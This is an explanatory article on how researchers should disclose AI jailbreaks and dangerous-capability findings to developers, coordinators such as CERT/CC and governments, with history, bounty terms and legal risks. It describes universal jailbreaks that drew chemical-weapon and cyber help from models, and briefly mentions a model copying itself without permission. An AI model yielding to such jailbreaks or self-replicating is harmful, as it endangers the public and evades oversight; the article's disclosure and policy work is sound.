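# Disclosing AI exploit demonstrations to governments before publication

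## What is an AI exploit demonstration, and what is coordinated disclosure?

An AI exploit demonstration shows, in a way others can repeat, that someone can make an AI system do something dangerous or that the system's safeguards fail. Anyone who has one must decide whom to tell, in what order, in how much detail, and when to publish. The usual practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first privately tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or on an agreed date. Some AI researchers now want finders to tell governments during that private stage too.

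Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and it works repeatedly on models from several companies. The researcher can write to those companies before posting a paper about it, but may not get a substantive reply. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The report, sent to the safety address of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, included redacted evidence that a model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026) that the only response was an automated reply.

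A flaw that affects several AI developers takes more work to report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Researchers had asked them more than once where to report such a flaw, and often it had to go to several places, each with its own form and expectations. The survey found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same weakness. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that informing a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

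### A flaw, a shared weakness or a capability

Whom to tell depends a good deal on what the demonstration shows.

When a flaw affects a single product, the person who finds it can report it to that product's maintainer and wait for a fix before publishing. For example, CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports to affected vendors, published a notice in February 2025 on PandasAI, a data-analysis tool that an attacker could manipulate into running arbitrary code.

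When many models share a weakness, there is no single developer to notify. In April 2025, for example, CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on a range of chatbot services. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) includes a harder case: a weakness in every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The people who devised the method did not deploy the affected products, and nobody has a list of the developers who did. The researcher with the multi-company jailbreak faces a milder version of this problem. Each company can fix its own model, but other companies' models that the researcher never tested may be just as vulnerable. If one of the models is open-weight, anyone can download and run it, and its developer cannot patch the copies already in circulation.

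A capability finding is evidence that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone bypassed a safeguard to get it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, separates such findings from vulnerabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* classifies jailbreaks as flaws, and abilities that bear on chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or model autonomy as "capabilities of concern".

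One demonstration can contain both. Barton-Cooper's screenshots showed that xAI's safeguards failed, and they were also some evidence of what the model could tell a would-be weapon builder. Blocking the jailbreak would fix the safeguard, but the knowledge would remain in the model, where another jailbreak might reach it. Finding out whether the instructions were any better than the results of a web search would take a separate test.

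A demonstration also differs from an incident, which Longpre and colleagues define as a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. The difference matters to the person reporting because some reporting systems accept only incidents and others only vulnerabilities.

### Full disclosure, non-disclosure and coordinated disclosure

CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes the main approaches to disclosure. One is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything at once, including a working proof of the flaw, and typically gives the vendor less than a day's warning, or none. Supporters argue that users then know what they are running and can demand a fix. However, attackers learn of the flaw at the same time.

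Non-disclosure keeps all information about the flaw private, sometimes by contract. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the bounty programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic reward jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons come close to this. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss even repaired jailbreaks outside the programme without express consent. It is unclear whether a participant could send the same jailbreak to a second company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements protect the companies' reputations more than public safety. They write from the perspective of people who report flaws, but they grant that publication before a fix could let someone do serious harm.

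In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor about the flaw, proposes a publication date and negotiates, sometimes through a third party such as CERT/CC. Until the agreed date, those who know about the flaw are under an embargo, meaning they do not publish. The announcement usually leaves out technical details that would help an attacker. If the two sides cannot agree on a date, CERT/CC accepts that the case may turn into full disclosure, which gives the finder some leverage over a slow vendor. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" (2025)* treats both steps as best practice, because private notice allows a fix before knowledge of the flaw spreads, and everyone affected should learn of it later through publication.

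### How software security arrived at coordination

In November 1988 a self-spreading program, the Morris worm, disrupted much of the early internet. According to Communications of the ACM, the attack led to the founding of the first Computer Emergency Response Team on 14 November. DARPA (1988), the US military research agency that set up the team, announced that the team would serve research users of the internet and have a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon. The centre, CERT/CC, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws ever since.

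Finders now had a place to send reports, but they and vendors still disagreed about when to publish. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) explains that finders used full disclosure as a deterrent against vendors that would not cooperate. Vendors preferred what they called "responsible disclosure". The dispute intensified in June 2010, when the Google engineer Tavis Ormandy published a Windows flaw, with code to exploit it, four days after notifying Microsoft, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Disclose Third Party Vulnerabilities*.

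The compromise that became normal practice gives the vendor a fixed period to develop and release a patch before the details are published. However, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, does not commit to a strict timeline. It allows publication without the vendor's consent in some cases, such as when the vendor is unresponsive or there is credible evidence of active attacks.

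The International Organization for Standardization has two standards for coordinated disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147 on disclosure and ISO/IEC 30111 on how a vendor handles a report internally. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) draws on ISO 29147 to describe coordinated disclosure as a process in which the finder makes a best effort to report to the vendor before publishing, and the eventual announcement includes advice on how to remedy or prevent the problem.

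### Why "coordinated" replaced "responsible"

In July 2010, the month after Ormandy's publication, Microsoft dropped the term "responsible disclosure" in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010). Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, explained in the company's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that "responsible" was subjective and had bogged vendors and finders down in argument. The drafters of the ISO standard had already cut the word from their title that April, according to Microsoft's *listening on all ports*. CERT/CC similarly objects, in another version of *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, that the word draws attention to who is good or bad and away from the problem.

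People had also used "responsible disclosure" for nearly opposite arrangements. According to Moussouris, most vendors meant that the finder told the vendor "and no one else" until the vendor issued a patch, so the vendor controlled the disclosure date. CERT/CC describes "responsible" disclosure as a process in which the finder announces a date and the vendor must adapt to it.

Moussouris conceded that the new practice started from the same premise as the old one, so the change was partly just a new name. But two differences matter for anyone thinking of telling a government. Microsoft now accepted reports made to CERT/CC or another trusted coordinator instead of the vendor, whereas the vendors' older definition had ruled out telling any third party. Microsoft also accepted publication before a patch when attacks were already under way.

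Some AI companies still use the older term. In October 2023, both Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum referred to a "responsible disclosure process".

### From security bugs to AI flaws

Machine-learning researchers were late to adopt coordinated disclosure. They tended to publish attacks without first warning the people who developed or used the algorithm, a practice that *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) calls a "zero notification paradigm".

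The security definition of a vulnerability also did not fit many AI problems. It requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A model that is biased against one group of job applicants may have no such weakness. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) therefore proposed the wider term "flaw", which they defined as any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design.

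Under one proposal, developers would judge reports of model flaws against their own documentation. Each developer would publish an extended model card, which states what the system is for, what it should not do and which problems the developer already knows about. A reporter submits sample inputs with the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data the reporter cannot see.

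The panel exists because model errors are often statistical. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss a message now and then. Cattell and colleagues argue that a report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way around the filter. An exploit demonstration has to be repeatable for the same reason.

The paper's scheme suits jailbreaks well wherever the card includes a promise that the system refuses dangerous requests. It is less suited to capability findings. One of its sample scope statements excludes attacks on a language model with no protections, and a developer could use similar wording to reject evidence that such a model gives dangerous help. The panel could still decide that an out-of-scope problem warrants public disclosure because of its potential impact. The process runs between the reporter, developer and panel, and includes no step for sending the report to a government.

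Cattell and colleagues also point to a case that closely followed the software pattern. Researchers found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately, and waited the standard 90 days before publishing.

*To Err is AI* (2024) describes a trial of the wider idea at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports over two days on OLMo, an openly released language model. Evidently, many people will write such reports when someone sets up a channel. But the organisers had arranged for developers to review and answer the reports, so the trial is poor evidence of what happens when a developer does not want to receive them.

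### Disclosure between developers

Companies have meanwhile been setting up their own channel. Under the heading *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) called for a process by which developers tell each other about significant risks they discover and the mitigations for them. Anthropic said it was piloting this with other AI labs and promised to tell governments what it learned about good disclosure practice. Later that month, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum announced in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) that they were developing such a process for both vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

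The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The update gives no figures for how much they shared or how quickly anyone acted on it. The Forum planned to pilot the arrangement with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. An independent researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member has no way to check whether the others hear of it.

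### Who else should hear of it

The CERT/CC guide describes coordinated disclosure as asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". The list of possible recipients for an AI exploit demonstration is fairly long, and each can do something different with the finding.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a developer can usually patch a jailbreak once it knows about it, though only on the systems it controls. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can find the other affected companies. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains that CERT/CC has been able to receive AI reports since July 2026 through FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, and that CERT/CC's experts will arrange disclosure with developers and vendors where they think a report warrants it.

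A government evaluator is a public body that tests AI models, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce or the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom. It can rerun the demonstration, try it on models the researcher could not access, and check whether a fix works. Governments also get some information from the companies themselves. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer may voluntarily brief an agency on a new capability or on preliminary findings from its own testing.

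Regulators can issue orders. For example, in June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to it over an alleged narrow jailbreak. Legislators can change what the law requires of every developer, but they act slowly. To write such laws, they need to know how common and serious a weakness is more than how to reproduce it.

Warning the public about a flaw helps if people can take precautions. In 2004, for example, CERT/CC advised people to switch browsers because of a flaw in the most popular one. A warning about a jailbreak is less useful, because the person using the model may be the attacker and the people in danger may never have used it.

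In software, the usual practice is to notify the vendor first. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave instead propose a clearinghouse that would receive and check reports, then coordinate the fix. It would notify all the affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. The clearinghouse was still a proposal in August 2026.

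## When should a government be told as well as the developer?

A researcher has good reason to tell a government when the developer cannot remove the danger alone, or when people outside the company need time to prepare. Neither usually applies to an ordinary software bug, because the vendor writes a patch and customers install it. AI flaws are often harder to fix, because a patch may only partly work or several developers may need one, and some findings have no patch.

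### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

In *Securing AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued that disclosure practices built for software would have to change. A programmer can often fix an ordinary bug with a small change to the code, but a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, so there may be no faulty line to correct. They cite a competition to make image classifiers resist pictures that an attacker has subtly altered. The winning entry needed extra training on over a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent. It still misclassified the altered pictures more than half the time.

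Fixing one weakness can also make another worse. A defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier for them to add one that isn't there. Vendors therefore sometimes leave a known flaw in place. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, an early language model, but decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining the model at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

The point about partial fixes has held up fairly well, although fixes have become quicker. Developers now surround their models with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. These defences also make the models less useful. For Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic widened what it calls the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests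 that the classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it could bypass the safeguards in every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

Lohn and Hoffman's claim that working exploits have little practical use is out of date. They had in mind attacks such as a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from an image-recognition system, which could fail if a single frame from the wrong angle revealed the launcher. They concluded that finders could include working exploits in their disclosures at less risk than for ordinary software. Jailbreaks don't have this limitation, since an attacker can type one into the same product the researcher tested. Research by one of Barton-Cooper and Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks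 in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the security-research project Disclose.io, mentions that the AI Security Institute used a universal jailbreak to obtain prohibited cyber content on every query it tried.

Jailbreaks still don't work every time. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that Google's staff may fail to reproduce a reported behaviour because it appears only about once in a hundred attempts. This makes reports hard to verify, but an attacker can also keep trying. Lohn and Hoffman's advice to supply a working exploit now makes sense mainly for private reports.

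When several developers share a weakness, some may never hear of it. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers either report nothing or tell only one developer. When a company builds a product on somebody else's model, an outsider also may not know which model the product uses or which company could fix the weakness.

Open-weight models are harder still, because users can retrain the copies they download, so even a complete list of official versions would miss many of those in use. Findings about a closed model's capabilities can give some warning of what open-weight models will do later. According to *Policy Pulse*, CAISI judged in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. That is one model in one field, but if the gap is typical,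 a government that hears early about a closed model's new hacking ability has only months before anyone can download something similar.

Lohn and Hoffman recommended telling both the vendor and the users who bear the risk of an unfixed flaw. When the flaw endangers people who are not users, for example because the model could help someone build a weapon, the nearest equivalent is to tell a public body that can act for them.

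### A proposal for warning governments early

For *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, then designed a system for reporting dual-use AI capabilities to the US government. A dual-use capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders.

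The finders in this system are AI developers, the evaluators they hire, independent researchers and government testers. They send their evidence to a clearinghouse, preferably inside the government. The law would require the leading developers to report, and others could report voluntarily. The clearinghouse checks the kind of danger each report concerns and passes noteworthy reports to "defenders", who include government agencies, AI companies, and businesses such as DNA manufacturers.

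O'Brien and colleagues would sort the reports by adapting a method that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. It assigns each flaw a recommended action, such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act", based on attributes like its technical impact and its likely effect on the public. Everyone would need to agree on what the categories mean, because one official might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause ten deaths, while another might require a thousand.

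Each kind of danger would have a working group with a lead agency, so that the clearinghouse could warn all the relevant people at once. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration might lead on nuclear weapons. If a capability threatened hundreds or thousands of lives, the president and the National Security Council would coordinate the response. Some dangers, such as a model that copies itself without permission, fall outside every existing agency's remit, and the clearinghouse would handle those until it found someone to take responsibility for them.

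O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the system with an imaginary model that, during training, becomes much better at attacking critical infrastructure. Its developer tells the clearinghouse, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find and patch weaknesses in infrastructure. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

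The story depends on defenders getting a head start, which O'Brien and colleagues say happens only if malicious actors do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. It also depends on the clearinghouse keeping up with reports. They estimate that 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten leading companies. They expect independent researchers to send more reports of lower credibility, and suggest marking reports from trusted sources as high priority, so a serious finding from an unknown researcher might have to wait. There could also be more reports than they estimate, since the DEF CON participants prepared 200 in two days, although those covered many kinds of model flaws.

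Only parts of this system exist. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, an executive order by President Biden required developers to give the Commerce Department some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress has not created the clearinghouse. The government evaluators are more established. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their safeguards. In mid-2026 Anthropic promised to cooperate more closely with the US government on pre-release testing and information sharing.

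Anthropic and other companies are drafting a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, partly so that developers and governments can discuss a finding in the same terms. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. Assessors can raise the score if no fix is likely soon. The scale is close to the standard for sorting reports that O'Brien and colleagues wanted, but it covers only one kind of danger, and the developers writing it would have their own models assessed with it.

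For independent researchers, the main route beyond the developer is through FLARE-AI to CERT/CC. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds that ten state bills on frontier AI put duties on developers, but that none protects researchers who use AI in security work.

### How well developers' own channels work

If developers reliably received and assessed researchers' reports and fixed the problems, researchers would have less need to tell anyone else. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the public disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors taken from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and collected 168 documents.

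The researchers classed 17 percent of the vendors as proactive because they explained how they handle reports of AI flaws. Another 44 percent were silent, meaning that they accepted security reports but their policies did not address AI. The remaining 39 percent, or 103 vendors, were classed as restrictive, but only seven of them explicitly excluded AI flaws. The researchers could find no reporting channel for the other 96.

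A vendor can be labelled proactive and still exclude jailbreaks from its bounty, as Google does. Only three of the 11 vendors whose policies mention jailbreaks treat them as eligible. Vendors that exclude AI flaws most often say that the behaviour is expected or that the reporter has shown no security impact.

These shares describe the whole AI industry, including many small companies. Among companies that provide models, only 8 percent had no channel. Piao and colleagues studied written policies, so they could not measure how often vendors reply or fix anything. Some vendors fix AI flaws even though their policies do not mention AI. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through the tool's AI agent.

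Barton-Cooper contacted xAI and got only an automated reply. A better-connected person may not get much further. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. He says that in its experience, developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for the fix and do not guarantee that they will act.

Developers grade the reports themselves, often against criteria they do not publish. One developer may give a jailbreak its highest rating while another barely reacts. Developers advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to underrate a successful jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits also encourages silence, since a record of the report could help someone prove negligence. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that a developer ignored a report for this reason.

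### Bounties and non-disclosure agreements

A researcher can apply to a bounty programme instead. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. OpenAI (2026) raised the reward for its biology programme from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. Both companies choose who may take part.

Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement covers the jailbreaks, the test questions and the identities of other participants. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* puts all prompts, outputs, findings and communications under a similar agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave read such terms as preventing participants from telling governments, and they want developers to add explicit exceptions for public bodies and other affected companies. Whether a company could enforce the terms against someone who warned an agency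 is a legal question. A researcher who might want to warn one should ask for written permission before signing.

The companies have some good reasons for confidentiality. Participants in Anthropic's programme receive a set of harmful biological questions to test with, and may learn details of the safeguards. In an earlier bounty, Anthropic asked researchers to attack classifiers that it had not yet released.

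These reasons, together with the danger of publishing before a fix, justify withholding the test questions and unfixed jailbreaks from the public. They are weaker reasons to forbid discussion of a fixed jailbreak, although it might still give an attacker hints about how the safeguards work. They seem weakest as reasons to forbid a confidential report to a government evaluator that already tests both companies' safeguards by agreement.

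Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible. After the US government restricted Fable 5, the company set up an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected vendors and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026, the company had not extended these terms to jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

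### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google allows more disclosure but accepts fewer kinds of finding. Brown and Jaycox describe its attitude as "we buy bugs, not silence." Reporters must give the company reasonable time to fix a problem, but it does not try to control what they disclose.

They give three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of the bounty. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be an infinite number of jailbreaks for any model, so a complete fix may be impossible. Google kept the exclusion when it launched a new AI bounty in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company thinks a reward programme is the wrong format for problems with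 content, and directs users to the reporting buttons in its products.

Duplicates and endless supply are sensible reasons not to pay for every jailbreak. The argument about sessions works for a user who gets a chatbot to write something rude, but it fails for weapons instructions because the victims would be outside the session. None of these arguments is a reason to make a researcher with a dangerous jailbreak use the same button as someone who dislikes an answer. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they got no acknowledgement and found nowhere to describe how a jailbreak worked.

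### The case against telling a government

Bringing in a government can slow a fix. If a developer can block a jailbreak in a few days, time spent finding the right agency and answering its questions may be wasted. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the offices that could act as a clearinghouse lack the staff to sort many reports, and that companies worried about liability may report too much. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, two experts from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute support reporting to developers, describing the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties as potentially useful for finding and fixing safeguard bypasses.

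Researchers can avoid delay fairly easily by writing to the developer at once, without waiting for an official to reply. Secrecy is harder to protect, because every additional recipient could leak the finding or have it stolen. O'Brien and colleagues found that AI companies already worry about leaks outside their own organisations. They want the clearinghouse to collect only what it needs to direct a report.

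A government may also keep the warning to itself. Lohn and Hoffman note that the UK explicitly does not disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", because it sees no security benefit in fixing one hole in such software. If officials applied the same reasoning to AI systems, many users might never learn of the risk.

A government can also overreact to a narrow or disputed finding, as some experts thought happened with the shutdown of Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who read the White House's report on the jailbreak, told The Atlantic that it showed "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Developers who fear a shutdown may be less willing to admit that a report is correct. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure over Fable 5 led Anthropic to open its cyber programme.

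All of these objections are strongest when one developer can fix the flaw and is answering messages, and much weaker when a developer has ignored the report or has no fix.

### Who should hear first about four kinds of finding

The research group Transluce has a useful test for when to warn a developer in advance. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon do real harm with it, and a feasible technical fix exists. If the developer has no such fix, the researcher needs to ask who else can reduce the danger.

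Suppose a malicious web page can make one company's coding assistant run an attacker's code. The company should hear first, because it can fix the flaw and nobody else needs the details yet. If the company does not reply, the researcher can report the flaw to CERT/CC. A government needs early notice only in unusual cases, such as when attacks have begun or an essential public service relies on the product.

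If a universal jailbreak gets weapons instructions from several companies' models, the first report should go to a government evaluator and every developer known to be affected, all on the same day. Warning only one developer leaves the others exposed. Telling the evaluator means someone outside the companies knows about the problem even if a developer disputes its severity or never answers. If the jailbreak produces only mildly offensive text, telling the developers is enough.

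The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it. If such a model gives a novice real help with a biological attack, the researcher should first check whether older models or a web search give the same help. If not, a government evaluator and the agency responsible for that danger should be told before anyone else. Anyone can already obtain the model, so by O'Brien and colleagues' reasoning, the defenders' head start lasts only as long as few people know what it can do. The developer should be told soon afterwards, since it can still change or delay its next model.

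Suppose an AI tool can design a dangerous protein that passes the checks DNA manufacturers run on customers' orders. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a case like this, in which the checks fail because they look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and the new design has the same function but a dissimilar sequence. The researcher should first tell the manufacturers and the government body responsible for biosecurity, both at the same time. The manufacturers can improve their screening, and the government can test the finding in a secure laboratory and alert companies the researcher missed. The researcher should tell the tool's developer next. The developer can limit who uses the tool, but customers with a similar tool could still exploit the gap until the manufacturers close it.

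## What does the law allow a researcher to test and share?

In the United States, a researcher who tests a jailbreak on their own account is much more likely to lose the account than to be prosecuted. The legal risk grows if the test accesses someone else's computer, if the model produces material that is a crime to possess, or if the researcher sends the report abroad. US law offers very little specific protection to an outsider who reports a dangerous model to an agency.

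### Terms of service

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms, which often prohibit practices such as reverse engineering and automated data collection. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets write that broad readings of these terms can deter researchers from looking for serious flaws. A company could sue for breach of contract, but suspending the account is quicker. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

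Some companies have carried out the threat to suspend accounts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the image generator Midjourney twice banned a man who had reported that it reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts to finish his project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. Researchers left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their main jailbreak study because its developer, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. They did not report any trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

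### US computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their access merely by misusing information they are entitled to reach. That ruling makes it hard to argue that a customer with a valid account commits a crime by typing a forbidden prompt. However, the Court left open whether a written rule, without any technical barrier, can put part of a system off limits.

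A researcher who is banned by a cease-and-desist letter and then opens a new account takes a much larger legal risk than one who breaks a rule on their first account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook after receiving such a letter.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". They must try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. *Policy Pulse* reported in May 2026 that the department still held this position, but that the policy does not bind courts, private litigants or state authorities.

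The policy fits AI misuse testing poorly because it uses "flaw" in the security sense, which may not cover a chatbot that gives out weapons instructions when its server is secure. Under *Van Buren*, a researcher who tests such a chatbot may have done nothing that needs excusing, but the policy gives little reassurance to anyone who is unsure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or synthetic intimate images may also fall outside protections written for security work.

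HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, has urged the department to extend the policy to good-faith AI research. The department was exploring protections for AI flaw disclosure in late 2024. But in January 2026, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, still said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

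On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the laws on computer misuse, identity fraud and wire fraud against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The section has no exception for good-faith research, but it also creates no new crime and does not mention the 2022 policy, so on paper a test that was lawful in May 2026 was still lawful in July.

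The order matters most to researchers who want to show that a model can hack. Prosecutors now have instructions to pursue the kind of offence a researcher would commit by pointing an AI agent at a company's live network without permission. Running the same demonstration on a network the researcher built involves no unauthorised access, and using an open-weight model on the researcher's own machine also avoids the developer's servers.

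### The United Kingdom and the rest of Europe

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also criminalises unauthorised access and has no defence for researchers. SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers* (2026) describes a report in which the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies to change the Act, argued that Britain had fallen behind other countries.

Ministers have accepted much of the criticism. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities" (Computer Weekly, 2025). In February 2026 opposition members tried in committee to make the government review the need for such a defence (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In May the government included reform of the Act in its National Security Bill, according to The Record.

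The proposal pleased the CyberUp Campaign, but Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that it was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. The defence Jarvis described also seems to be for people who find security flaws in computer systems, so someone who gets weapons instructions from a chatbot might not qualify, for much the same reason as under the American policy.

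There is no EU-wide safe harbour. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity encourages but does not require member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers. Belgium and Portugal have written protection into law. Researchers in Belgium can look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission if they have no intent to harm, do no more than necessary, and promptly report the flaw to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They also need the centre's consent to publish. Portugal amended its cybercrime law along similar lines in December 2025, and it also requires researchers to notify the national authority.

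In these two countries, then, the protection depends on telling the government, and a researcher who warned only the developer could lose it. However, both laws concern vulnerabilities in information systems, so they are a better fit for a coding assistant that an attacker can hijack than for a model that can provide dangerous biological information.

### Copyright law and jailbreaks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant exemptions, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, AI researchers asked for another so they could test generative AI for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output.

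The Librarian refused, but the Copyright Office's reasons helped the researchers. The Office found that guardrails such as filters and safety training do not control access in the sense the law requires, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts will get past them. A jailbreak prompt is processed like any other prompt, so typing one is not "circumvention". The Office reached the same conclusion about opening new accounts and about the methods researchers had described for coping with limits on how fast they can send requests. But hacking a login system could break the law.

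The Copyright Office believed that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over who may use their services, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. It added that it was not approving the conduct. Opening a new account, which the Office considered harmless under copyright law, could still be unauthorised access after a cease-and-desist letter.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed, according to the final rule (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). The agency thought some prompts could fall under section 1201 and supported an exemption. The Librarian urged Congress to consider the wider issue. A researcher threatened under section 1201 can cite the Office's reasoning, but a judge does not have to follow it.

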